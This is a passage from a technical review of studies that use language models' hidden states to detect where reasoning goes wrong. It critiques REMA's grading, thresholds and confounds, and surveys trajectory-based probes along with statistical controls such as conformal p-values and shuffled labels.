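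Difficulty could have the same effect. Subhnil and colleagues cite an experiment in which a linear probe separated the competition problems that a reasoning model would fail from those it would solve. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so it must have relied on something about the problem or the model's familiarity with it. *REMA* averages the hidden states of generated tokens, but these tokens attend to the prompt and can carry the same information.

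Comparing correct and failed attempts at the same question would remove this problem, because both would share the same topic and difficulty. *REMA* doesn't make this comparison, so its distances show that a model's wrong answers differ from its right ones, but not that the difference arose during the reasoning.

### Failures that may be correct answers

Li and colleagues report surprisingly low accuracies. Qwen3-4B solved 22.3% of the school word problems in GSM8K and 17.4% of the MATH problems, and Llama 3.2 3B solved 10.3% of GSM8K. Even the 90-billion-parameter Llama model solved only 24.3% of GSM8K.

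The developers' figures are several times higher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 87.8% on GSM8K for the base version of the 4B model, with four worked examples in the prompt. On MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Li and colleagues used, it gives 84.8% for the instruction-tuned model without extended thinking and 97.0% with it. For Llama 3.2 3B, the model card on NVIDIA's *Model Information* page lists 77.7% on GSM8K with eight worked examples. Li and colleagues gave no examples and used a later release of Qwen3-4B. But a later release is unlikely to be so much worse, and leaving out examples would not normally lower an instruction-tuned model's score by 60 or 70 points on problems of this kind.

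The grading may well have marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. If the key has "18" and the model writes "$18.00" or "The answer is 18", an exact match fails unless the program extracts the number first. On MATH-500, the developers' accuracy figure of 84.8% would leave 76 wrong answers, but Li and colleagues' grading produced 413. If the developers' figure held here, about four in five of those "failures" would be correct answers. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, the model card's figure would put the share at about three quarters.

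Another explanation is that the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. Li and colleagues don't report their prompts, so we can't rule this out. Most of the wrong answers would then be genuine errors, but they would be failures to guess a result in a few tokens, with no chain of reasoning in which to locate a mistake. Either explanation is a problem for the study's use of these datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching might count nearly correct reasoning as wrong, but they leave this for future refinement and don't discuss how large the effect could be.

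The reference sets have problems as well. On GPQA, the smaller models scored between 20.6% and 26.4%, about what random guessing achieves on questions with four options, so many of their solutions, correct or not, are probably guesses. On MATH, Qwen2.5-VL 3B had only about 57 correct answers. With so few, an unusual but sound solution could easily lie far from even its five nearest neighbours.

We can't tell from the published distances how mislabelled answers affected the gap. If only the last few tokens caused the mismatch, the averages would hardly change, the mislabelled solutions would lie near the correct ones, and the measured gap would be too small. If the accepted answers were bare numbers and the rejected ones full explanations, the difference in format could create the gap by itself. Mislabelling is less likely on SNLI-VE, because its answers come from two fixed labels and the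 models score well on it, so the gap there suggests that formatting isn't the whole explanation. However, deciding whether a sentence fits a picture is very different from producing the long mathematical traces in which one would want to find an error.

Mislabelling might also explain a result that Li and colleagues seem to have read backwards. They report a significant negative correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and the relative deviation of its failures, and infer that failures deviate more on harder tasks. They suggest that the manifold of correct reasoning may be narrower on those tasks, so that small deviations grow. But the coefficient they print is positive (ρ = 0.598), and their accuracies and distances also give a positive correlation. In the rows above, relative deviations are lower on GPQA, where accuracy is low (0.20 and 0.27), than on SNLI-VE, where it is high (0.49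 to 0.79). This is the opposite of the pattern that the narrower manifold was meant to explain. One possible reason is that the low-scoring tasks have the most correct answers mislabelled as failures, which would bring the averages for failed and correct solutions closer together. Checking this would require regrading the answers.

### Following the movement between layers

*REMA* compares positions: at each layer, it asks how far one vector is from others. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, object to relying on positions because a hidden state also contains the words, the topic and the format of the text. A probe trained on such states may learn the wording of its training set. They instead use the change from one layer to the next:

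d(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ+1) − h(i, ℓ)

Subtracting a token's hidden state at one layer from its hidden state at the next gives what the next layer's attention and feed-forward blocks added. Anything the hidden state carries unchanged from layer to layer cancels out. Damirchi and colleagues collect these changes for all tokens and layers and feed them in order to an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The LSTM returns the probability that the text contains the right answer.

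They tested this mainly on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, school science and short passages. The language model reads a question followed by one of the answer options, and the LSTM judges that option. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained the LSTM on one dataset and tested it on eight others, and did this with eight different training sets. Each time, its average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets was higher than that of a linear probe on the middle layer, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. When trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the LSTM reached 79.3% and the probe 70.5%.

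This fits the view that probes learn wording, but most of the advantage over the probe probably comes from using many layers and tokens in sequence rather than from cancelling fixed content. When Damirchi and colleagues gave the same LSTM the hidden states themselves instead of the changes, it did better on unfamiliar datasets for two of the three training sets, reaching 83.6% with ARC-Challenge. The changes did clearly better only after training on OpenBookQA, whose prompts usually include a supporting fact, with 76.8% against 69.9%.

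Other tests support that reading. When restricted to the middle layer, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.3% to 70.4%, no better than the probe. A network that received all the changes but averaged them, ignoring their order, lost between 3.6 and 6.1 points, depending on the training set. The tasks differ from those in *REMA*, but this loss suggests that averaging over tokens discards useful information about correctness.

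Damirchi and colleagues also tried simpler measures that need no training, such as the size of each change and how sharply its direction turns between layers. The size of the change did best, but no measure worked consistently across datasets and models. Ordinary probes also had no single best layer. On OpenBookQA, their accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% over the last 16 layers and peaked at a different depth than on the easier ARC questions.

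Damirchi and colleagues' classifier produces one score for a whole question and answer, so it does not identify a layer or a step. The model only read answer options taken from the datasets. They leave it to future work to find the token and layer at which an option begins to diverge, and to apply the method to reasoning that a model has written itself.

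## Separating divergence from normal variation

Distances between hidden states have no fixed scale. In Li and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the average distance to the nearest correct answers grows more than ninetyfold from the first layer to the last, for both correct and failed answers. A distance of 40 would be enormous at layer 10 but small at layer 35. The last six layers contribute more than half of the 36-layer averages quoted in the previous section. Distances also depend on the size of the reference set. When Li and colleagues kept only a random half of the answers, the average distances rose by 6% to 7%, because points are farther from their nearest neighbours when there are fewer of them. A threshold chosen with one reference set therefore doesn't carry over to a larger one.

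*REMA* accounts for scale by setting its threshold, μ + 2σ, separately for each layer. This is reasonable for testing one layer once, but *REMA* applies the threshold to every layer and keeps the first crossing.

### Thirty-six chances of a false alarm

If the distances of correct solutions follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of them lie above μ + 2σ at any given layer. These are false alarms, since nothing went wrong in those solutions. The chance that a correct solution crosses the threshold at one or more of 36 layers depends on how closely the layers are related. If they were independent, it would be

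1 − (1 − 0.02275)³⁶ ≈ 0.56

so the rule would assign a divergence layer to more than half of the correct solutions. If the layers were perfectly correlated, a solution that was unusual at one layer would be equally unusual at all of them, and the rate would stay at 2.3%. The true rate lies somewhere in between. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers must be strongly related, but layers 2 and 34 may have little in common. Li and colleagues could have measured the rate by applying the rule to the correct solutions, whose distances they had already computed, but they do not report it.

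The 2.3% figure assumes that distances are normally distributed. Distances can't fall below zero but can be very large, so their distribution may have a long upper tail. For an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, 5% of values exceed μ + 2σ, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 36 independent layers would be 84%. Without any assumption about the shape, the only guarantee is that at most 20% of values lie that far above the mean. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, instead computes the distances between hidden states in a normal set and sets the threshold at a quantile, so that a fixed share of those distances, say 5%, lies beyond it. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* similarly uses the 90th percentile, which leaves about a tenth of a group outside its own boundary. A quantile gives the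 intended false-alarm rate at one layer regardless of skew, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with repeated checks.

Taking the earliest crossing also shifts false alarms toward early layers, because each solution is counted only at its first crossing. If layers were perfectly correlated, all false alarms would fall on the first layer. If layers were independent, about 30% would fall in the first eight layers and 17% in layers 24 to 31, although both blocks contain the same number of layers. Lowering the threshold strengthens this bias. At μ + σ, 15.9% of correct solutions would exceed the threshold at each layer under a normal distribution, and 75% of first crossings would fall in the first eight layers even if no layer differed from any other. An early peak in a chart of divergence layers is therefore weak evidence that failures begin early.

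### The same failures with two thresholds

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters for Qwen2.5-VL 3B on AI2D (science diagrams) and MathVista (visual mathematics). The table gives the number of failed answers whose divergence layer fell in each block, first with a threshold of one standard deviation and then with two. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts and accuracies. The model answered 73.5% of the 3,088 AI2D questions and 55.8% of the 1,000 MathVista questions correctly, so it gave about 818 and 442 wrong answers.

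| Dataset and threshold | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 | Layers 32 and above | Total | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D, μ + σ | 270 | 9 | 17 | 23 | 12 | 331 | 40% |
| AI2D, μ + 2σ | 55 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 10 | 115 | 14% |
| MathVista, μ + σ | 100 | 39 | 52 | 51 | 2 | 244 | 55% |
| MathVista, μ + 2σ | 35 | 7 | 8 | 60 | 1 | 111 | 25% |

At the threshold used in the main experiments, about 86% of the failures on AI2D and 75% of those on MathVista have no divergence layer. They stay within the normal variation of correct answers at every layer, so the method does not return a location for most wrong answers. These results are compatible with the large average gap between failures and correct answers, since a minority of distant failures can raise the average, or most failures can lie slightly farther out without crossing the threshold.

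It is also unclear whether the remaining 14% and 25% are more than false alarms. If failures behaved exactly like correct answers, the rule would still flag between 2.3% and 56% of them, depending on how the layers are correlated. On AI2D, that is between 19 and about 460 answers, and the observed 115 is well within this range. Measuring how many correct answers the rule flags would resolve the question. Most of the 115 would reflect a real difference if the rule flagged 3% of correct answers, but none of them would have to if it flagged 14%.

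Raising the threshold moves the MathVista peak from layers 0–7 to layers 24–31. A failure that crosses the higher threshold at some layer has crossed the lower one there or earlier, so at least 9 of the 60 failures in layers 24–31 had an earlier divergence layer under the lower threshold. Li and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that many failures begin with minor deviations in early layers and that severe deviations emerge later. They suggest varying the threshold to distinguish minor deviations from severe ones. That could be right, but the early crossings that disappear are also the ones that chance would produce most often.

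The late peak on MathVista is harder to dismiss than the early peak on AI2D, because taking the earliest crossing favours early layers. Over half of the flagged failures on MathVista fall in layers 24 to 31, compared with the 17% expected from independent false alarms. This peak probably has a cause other than the earliest-crossing rule. It could come from a real difference between right and wrong answers, longer upper tails at those layers, or a difference in the questions.

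The rule also ignores everything after the first crossing. A solution that rises above the threshold at layer 3 and returns to the middle of the correct solutions at layer 4 has the same divergence layer as one that also crosses at layer 3 but stays above the threshold through layer 35. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem along the text of the trace. It calls a single divergence point an analytical simplification, because a trace may drift away and return several times, and it computes a distance for every span of text instead of stopping at the first large one. Reporting the deviation at every layer would similarly show whether it lasts.

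### Two columns that appear to be swapped

The appendix of *REMA* contains two further checks, one on the number of neighbours and one on the number of samples. In both, the column headings for correct and failed answers appear to be swapped. The tables list distances for Qwen3-4B on GPQA at each of the model's 36 layers. With 5 neighbours and all the data, the column headed as correct sums to 1,343.02 and the one headed as error to 1,058.48, or averages of 37.31 and 29.40 per layer. The main results contain the same two numbers for the same model and task, but there 37.31 is the figure for failed answers and 29.40 the figure for correct ones.

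A second coincidence supports this reading. In the check on sample size, the columns for a 70% subsample average 38.40 under "correct" and 30.22 under "error". Li and colleagues' comparison with larger models lists the same two figures for Qwen3-4B on GPQA, but with 38.40 for failed answers. It seems very likely that the headings are reversed, although only the original data could confirm it.

Li and colleagues interpret the two tables in opposite ways. In the discussion of neighbours, they write that failed answers are consistently farther out than correct ones, which contradicts the headings but agrees with the main results. In the discussion of sample size, they follow the headings and write that correct answers are more spread out. They suggest that correct reasoning may need a wider region of the space because GPQA demands a lot of knowledge, while a failing model may be "collapsing"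 into a compact region as it settles too early on a wrong answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the pattern it explains probably doesn't exist. It also fits either result, since failures that lie far out can be described as having left the manifold and failures that lie close together as having collapsed. Li and colleagues conclude that their framework holds in either case because the two groups differ. But a hypothesis that predicts only that the groups will differ is nearly impossible to refute when they also differ in topic, difficulty and wording. The prediction needs to specify, before anyone looks at the distances, whether failures will lie farther out or closer together.

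With the headings corrected, the tables contain two results that Li and colleagues don't discuss. The relative gap between the groups depends heavily on the number of neighbours. These are averages over the 36 layers, calculated from the published columns:

| Neighbours | Correct answers | Failed answers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.40 | 37.31 | 27% |
| 10 | 35.26 | 39.31 | 11% |
| 15 | 38.35 | 41.03 | 7% |
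| 20 | 40.40 | 42.36 | 5% |

With 20 neighbours, correct and failed answers are tied at 2.17 at the first layer, and most of the gap between them disappears over all layers. Li and colleagues describe the gap as robust because failed answers stay farther out in every case. Correct answers seem to have a handful of very close neighbours that failed answers lack, but both groups are about equally far from a larger group of correct answers. Small groups of similar questions that the model tends to get right would produce this pattern, as would an answer format that the grader accepts and several correct answers share almost word for word.

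With 5 neighbours, failed answers are already 23% farther out at the first layer, and the gap stays between 23% and 29% at every later layer. On average, then, the two groups don't start to diverge at any particular layer. The first layer has done very little processing, so a gap of this size there suggests that the answers already differed in their words. This may not hold in other settings. When Li and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.2 11B on SNLI-VE in two dimensions, correct and failed answers were thoroughly mixed at the first layer and well separated at the last.

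### Testing the rule on correct solutions

To estimate how often normal variation triggers a false alarm, one can hold some correct solutions out of the reference set and run them through the same procedure as the failed ones. The share that receives a divergence layer is the false-alarm rate. This requires no assumptions about normality or the correlation between layers, because the held-out solutions have whatever skew and correlation the real data have. The solutions must be held out because a threshold tends to fit the solutions used to set it better than new ones.

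The same idea gives a threshold that accounts for checking many layers. Each held-out correct solution has a largest deviation across all layers, and the threshold goes near the top of these maxima. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ at each layer is enough to put the deviations on a common scale first. Without this step, the largest deviation would nearly always come from the last layers, where all distances are large.

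Take the invented example from the previous section, with three layers and a failed answer at distances 2.4, 6.5 and 12.0. Given the means and standard deviations there, it lies 1.3, 2.5 and 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that nine held-out correct solutions have these standardised deviations:

| Correct solution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
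| B | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| E | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| G | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| H | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| I | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The original rule flags two of the nine correct solutions, C at layer 1 and F at layer 3, even though no layer has more than one correct solution above 2. If we accept a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold becomes 2.7, the largest of the nine maxima. A tenth correct solution of the same kind is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of exceeding the other nine. The failed answer still exceeds the threshold, but at layer 3 instead of layer 2, where the original rule flagged it.

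This is a simple case of conformal inference, which judges a new case by its rank among known ones. If M is the new solution's maximum and n the number of held-out correct solutions, its p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out maxima ≥ M) / (n + 1)

For the failed answer, the p-value is (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states two conditions for such a p-value to be valid. The scoring method must not have been fitted to the held-out cases. Under the hypothesis being tested, the new case must also be exchangeable with them, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. A failed answer to a harder question, or to one on another topic, doesn't meet the second condition, so its p-value may be small only because the question was unusual.

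Setting solutions aside can leave too few to set a reliable threshold when a model has few correct ones. Qwen3-4B had about 118 correct answers on GPQA by Li and colleagues' grading. If half of them went into the reference set, 59 would remain, and a threshold at the 95th percentile would depend on the three most unusual. When researchers try several thresholds, as Li and colleagues did, the one that looks best may also have benefited from chance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on the false-positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so a researcher can choose one after seeing the results. It also deals with the dependence that arises when many new cases are ranked against the same held-out set.

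Brain researchers face the same problem when they use electrical recordings to find when a response begins. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) notes that 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level give at least one false alarm about 54% of the time. Rousselet simulated 10,000 recordings with a response that began at 160 milliseconds and compared ways of finding its start. A threshold based on the maximum over all time points put the start too early in only 1.5% of recordings, compared with 32.3% for a common method that limits the share of false alarms among all detections. But the maximum threshold was typically 44 milliseconds late, because the weak early response did not reach it. The stricter threshold in the worked example has the same weakness, so it may have missed a real departure by the failed answer at layer 2.

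Rousselet also argues that no threshold of this type tests for the start of an effect, because a start requires a stretch without the effect followed by a stretch with it, and a value below the threshold doesn't establish that there was no effect. He had better results with an algorithm that searches the whole curve for a change. Its estimates were typically 24 milliseconds late and were too early in 5.6% of recordings, though it assumes there is a change to find. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on the layers of a language model, where the profile may rise too gradually for any one layer to count as the start.

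### Comparing like with like

Held-out solutions control false alarms only if they resemble the failed ones in everything except correctness. The most direct way to match them is to sample many attempts at each question and compare the failed attempts with the correct ones. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, 40 attempts give about 12 correct ones, enough for 5 neighbours with a few left to hold out. Researchers can pool the standardised deviations from many questions to set the threshold.

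The comparison leaves out questions that the model always solves or never solves. The questions it never solves include most of the capability gaps, which made up more than half of the incorrect traces in Subhnil and colleagues' data. The correct attempts also need to cover the different ways of solving a question. If eleven of them use algebra and one uses a diagram, the diagram will look like a divergence, and so will a diagram in a failed attempt, wherever the mistake was.

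Failed and correct traces also need to be matched for length. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) scores each step of a trace by its closeness to a set of known errors and classifies the trace by its highest score, so longer traces have more chances of a high score. If each harmless step had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, a trace of 20 such steps would exceed it 33% of the time and one of 60 steps 70% of the time. If failed traces tend to be longer, such a score would separate them from correct ones even if it detected no errors.

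Position in the trace has a similar effect, because hidden states change as a solution proceeds from setting up the problem to stating an answer. Subhnil and colleagues found that their probe's estimate of correctness was lower at the unrecoverable step than at other steps of the same trace. When they compared that step only with steps at a similar position, within 15% of the trace's length, the drop remained for the 8B model. They could no longer detect a drop for the 4B model, but they had only about a tenth as many traces to test.

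A researcher can also use failed solutions as the reference set and measure how far correct ones lie from them. The two reference sets must be the same size, since distances shrink as a set grows. If correct solutions lie as far from failed ones as failed ones do from correct ones, the two groups differ, but there is no evidence that correct solutions occupy a special region that failed ones leave. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison.

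### Shuffled labels and random networks

Even a careful pipeline can produce a spurious pattern, so it helps to run it on data with no real pattern. One way is to shuffle the "correct" and "failed" labels, rebuild the reference set, recompute the divergence layers, and repeat this many times. If c of B shuffled runs give results at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c) / (B + 1). With 20 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

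The labels must be shuffled within each question. Shuffling them across the whole dataset would break their link to topic as well as to reasoning, so a result from the real labels that was based entirely on topic would still look significant. Each shuffle must also give all the layers of a solution the same label, to preserve the correlation between layers.

The other way is to replace the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights. When the hidden states were averaged over each of 300 sentences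 from film reviews, some combinations of layer and direction still correlated with whether the review was positive.

A correction for the number of tests would remove that result, but a second experiment showed a problem that such corrections can't fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for the same property on every layer of the normal BERT and of 100 versions with random weights. Probes on every layer of the normal model did far better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the random versions, although the advantage over them grew in later layers. Most of the information the probes used was evidently already in the words and survived a pass through an untrained network.

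The same control would suit *REMA*, which also averages hidden states over a text. The control would run the existing questions and answers through a copy of the model with random weights and measure the distances again. If failed answers were still about a quarter farther out, their wording would be enough to explain the gap. This is a real possibility because the gap varies little across the layers of Qwen3-4B.

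Researchers should tune choices such as the layer, pooling method and threshold on one set of questions and test them on another. All attempts at a question should stay in the same set, because they resemble one another and a method could otherwise learn to recognise the question. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* splits its data this way, using 70% of the problems for fitting and 30% for testing. It then reports an AUROC for each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block, and marks those above 0.65. With many heads, a few may reach that level by chance, so researchers should compare the highest AUROC across heads with the highest obtained after shuffling the labels.

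The uncertainty of a result should also reflect the number of questions, since 50 attempts at one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Subhnil and colleagues therefore resample whole questions to compute their intervals. Before evaluating any probe, they also decided that it had to beat the best method without hidden states by at least 0.05 AUROC. One of their classifiers, which separates capability gaps from PIT traces, beat that method by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model, so they count it as meeting the margin only for the 8B model.

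## When correct and incorrect solutions separate during generation

A divergence layer identifies a depth in the network but not a position in the trace. To find the position, researchers track the hidden state at a fixed layer as the model writes. If correct and incorrect solutions start out alike and later diverge, the point where they diverge is an obvious candidate for the error. Several studies find that the difference is clearest near the end of the trace, but the error could still have occurred almost anywhere in it.

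### Following a solution from step to step

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and one trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. It mainly used GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. The models were prompted to begin their steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker such as "####" before the final answer. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so it produced one solution per problem.

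Sun and colleagues kept the hidden states from each solution at the token just before each step marker and the token just before the answer marker. A four-step solution gives five states. The first comes from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and the last from the end of step 4.

Sun and colleagues then trained linear probes to recognise which step a state came from. For steps 1 and 2, accuracy was above 0.99 from the lowest layers onwards. For steps 3 to 5, the base and instruction-tuned models came close to that accuracy only in deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that each step has its own region in the space of hidden states. Some of this is unsurprising, because the state before step 1 always follows the same closing words of the prompt, and the model has to keep count to write the next number. When the prompt imposed no format, the same probes reached 0.83 to 0.93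 at their best layers. But each probe only separates one position from the other five, so if the six were equally common, a probe that always output "no" would be right 83% of the time.

For the comparison of correct and incorrect solutions, they measured how far the last-layer state moved while the instruction-tuned model wrote each step:

| Movement while writing | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Difference |
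|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 170.11 | 169.83 | −0.2% |
| The second-last step | 79.91 | 75.65 | −5.3% |
| The last step | 115.01 | 101.62 | −11.6% |

Correct and incorrect solutions move equally far during step 1, but incorrect solutions move less in the last two steps. The two groups' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either of those steps. The pattern also holds among solutions with exactly four steps, so it doesn't arise only because incorrect solutions have more steps.

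Hidden states move equally far in correct and incorrect solutions at first, and Sun and colleagues infer that the solutions start on a common path. The states could still be moving in different directions, so the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained on the states themselves are better evidence. Classifiers using the states around the first two or three steps predicted whether the final answer was correct with an average AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.63.

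### Predicting the outcome before the answer line

Correctness is much easier to predict late in the solution. Sun and colleagues combined the hidden state before the answer marker with the hidden state's movement during the last step. The AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and peaked at 0.87 for the best layer in a single training run. Over three runs with different random seeds, the best layer averaged 0.852. The number of steps alone gave 0.649, and features of the model's output probabilities gave 0.765. When they balanced correct and incorrect solutions for length, the hidden states still gave 0.847, so length explains little of this result.

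In Sun and colleagues' appendix, the hidden state before the answer marker scored 0.859 on its own and 0.853 when they added the state's movement, with the same compression in both cases. This doesn't support their argument that correctness shows in how a solution reaches its end as well as in where it ends.

They also describe the prediction as made in the middle of reasoning, before the model gives its answer, but this is true only of the formal answer line. The state before the marker comes after the last step, when a solution has usually stated its result. In the example of 5 − 2(3 − 7), the model has written −3 twice by the end of step 4. A classifier at that point could be judging a finished answer, as the probes of Zhang and colleagues did, rather than predicting a failure.

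The classifier also transfers poorly. Trained on GSM8K, it reached 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It reached only 0.60 on GSM8K problems without the imposed format. That last test used the same model and the same kind of problem, so much of what the classifier had learned must depend on the solution's layout.

### Changes from token to token

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* doesn't rely on step markers. For the hidden state h(i, ℓ) at token *i* and layer *ℓ*, it defines two quantities:

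change over time = ‖h(i, ℓ) − h(i−1, ℓ)‖

change over layers = ‖h(i, ℓ) − h(i, ℓ−1)‖

The study rescales the traces to a common length by linear interpolation, which estimates a value between two tokens as a weighted average of the values at those tokens. The 90% position is then token 900 in a trace of 1,000 tokens and token 3,600 in a trace of 4,000.

The late contrast described at the start of this report came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. Its correct traces tended to show larger changes than its incorrect ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the gap was widest in subjects like mathematics and physics and much smaller in history and law. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed little contrast anywhere. The two models differ in size and developer as well as in reasoning training, so we can't tell from this pair alone which difference matters.

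Rescaling also lines up endings that may not be comparable. Generation stopped at 16,384 tokens, so any failed trace that hit this limit ends in the middle of an argument, while a correct trace ends by stating an answer. A few such truncated traces could make the groups differ near the end even if they were otherwise alike.

The study then scores each trace by its average change over time, giving more weight to the layers where the change between layers is largest. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 from the first quarter of the tokens and 0.84 from the whole trace. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. However, shorter traces were more often correct, and the number of tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH-500. The score still predicted correctness among MATH-500 traces of similar length.

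### Direct and wandering paths

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, used three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters. They cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each block. If g(1), …, g(N) are the averages at one layer, their three measures are:

net change = ‖g(N) − g(1)‖ / N

cumulative change = ‖g(2) − g(1)‖ + … + ‖g(N) − g(N−1)‖

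aligned change = the average cosine of the angle between each move g(n) − g(n−1) and the overall displacement g(N) − g(1)

The last measure is high when most moves lead towards the final state. Vilas and colleagues averaged each measure over layers and tested it on 198 GPQA questions, 30 problems from AIME 2025 and 180 route-planning problems, with five traces for each. Correct traces had more net change, more aligned change and less cumulative change, with average AUROCs of 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74. They interpret this as successful reasoning taking a more direct path to its final state than failed reasoning does.

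This result can be consistent with the other two studies, where correct solutions moved more, because those studies measured movement per step or per token, while cumulative change is a total. Failed traces can move less at each token and still have a larger total if they are longer.

Length may in fact explain much of the pattern. Suppose that a trace wanders at random, with every move of size *s* and at right angles to all the others, which is nearly true of random directions in thousands of dimensions. The overall displacement is then s√(N − 1), and the three measures depend only on the number of blocks:

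| Blocks | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | s√(N − 1) / N | s(N − 1) | 1 / √(N − 1) |
| 5 | 0.40s | 4s | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.24s | 16s | 0.25 |

The longer trace looks worse on all three measures, although it wanders in exactly the same way.

Vilas and colleagues compared their measures with length when choosing among five answers. Picking the shortest answer was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than majority voting. Accepting the first trace whose measure passed a threshold, and voting if none did, was 2.6 points more accurate than majority voting alone. The measures therefore probably contain information besides length, but the AUROCs don't show how much.

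Correcting for length can even reverse a finding, as Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They measured directness, the overall displacement divided by the length of the path, on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. In the raw data, harder problems had less direct paths. After they removed the part of directness predicted by a regression on length, harder problems had more direct paths in all three fields. They studied difficulty rather than correctness, but the same correction matters when failures come mostly from hard problems.

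### Comparing attempts at the same question

Researchers usually train a probe on intermediate states by labelling each state correct or incorrect according to the final answer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, object that this mixes states from different questions and different stages of reasoning. States from hard questions nearly all receive the label "incorrect", so a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. Stages are mixed because the second step may set up the problem in one solution but contain the main calculation in another.

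To measure the effect of mixing questions, they sampled 32 attempts at each question from four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained an ordinary probe on the hidden states 15% of the way through each trace and tested it in two ways. One test pooled attempts at different questions. The other ranked correct attempts only against incorrect attempts at the same question. The AUROCs, averaged over the four models, were:

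| Test set | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the early signal therefore came from differences between questions. The exception was the R1-trained Llama model on GSM8K, with 0.63 and 0.62. In another test, He and colleagues cut GSM8K traces short, added "The answer is", and let the model finish. When they cut the traces near the start, almost none of the completions were right, yet a probe at the same position predicted the outcome of the full trace well. This would be expected if the probe was detecting the question's difficulty. However, they trained these probes on data pooled across questions, and a probe trained to compare attempts at the same question might detect more signal.

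Their own method, PAIR, does make that comparison. It assigns each step to a phase according to its relative position. For step *j* of a trace with *L* steps, and *K* phases in total,

phase = 1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1))

With five phases, the four steps of the running example fall into phases 1, 2, 4 and 5. PAIR trains a linear scorer for each phase on pairs of states, one from a correct attempt and one from an incorrect attempt at the same question. The scorer is trained to give the state from the correct attempt the higher score.

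On new questions, the scorers generally did better in later phases. In the final phase, the within-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 for Gemma3-4B on GSM8K to 0.94 for the R1-trained Llama on logic puzzles. The late separation therefore persists among solutions to the same question, so differences between questions cannot fully explain the findings of Sun and colleagues.

This doesn't rule out other explanations. The final-phase state comes just before a concluding phrase such as "therefore", when the result is often already in the text. He and colleagues counted answers that their program couldn't read as incorrect, so a scorer could do better by recognising malformed endings. Attempts in the same phase can also differ greatly in length. PAIR beat most of the ordinary probes in the comparison, but it learned from up to 32 traces per question while they learned from one, so part of its lead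 may come from having more data.

### Pushing solutions back towards the correct path

If the late difference only reflects that a solution has failed, changing the hidden states at that point should do little good. Sun et al. and He et al. both tried changing them, a technique called steering.

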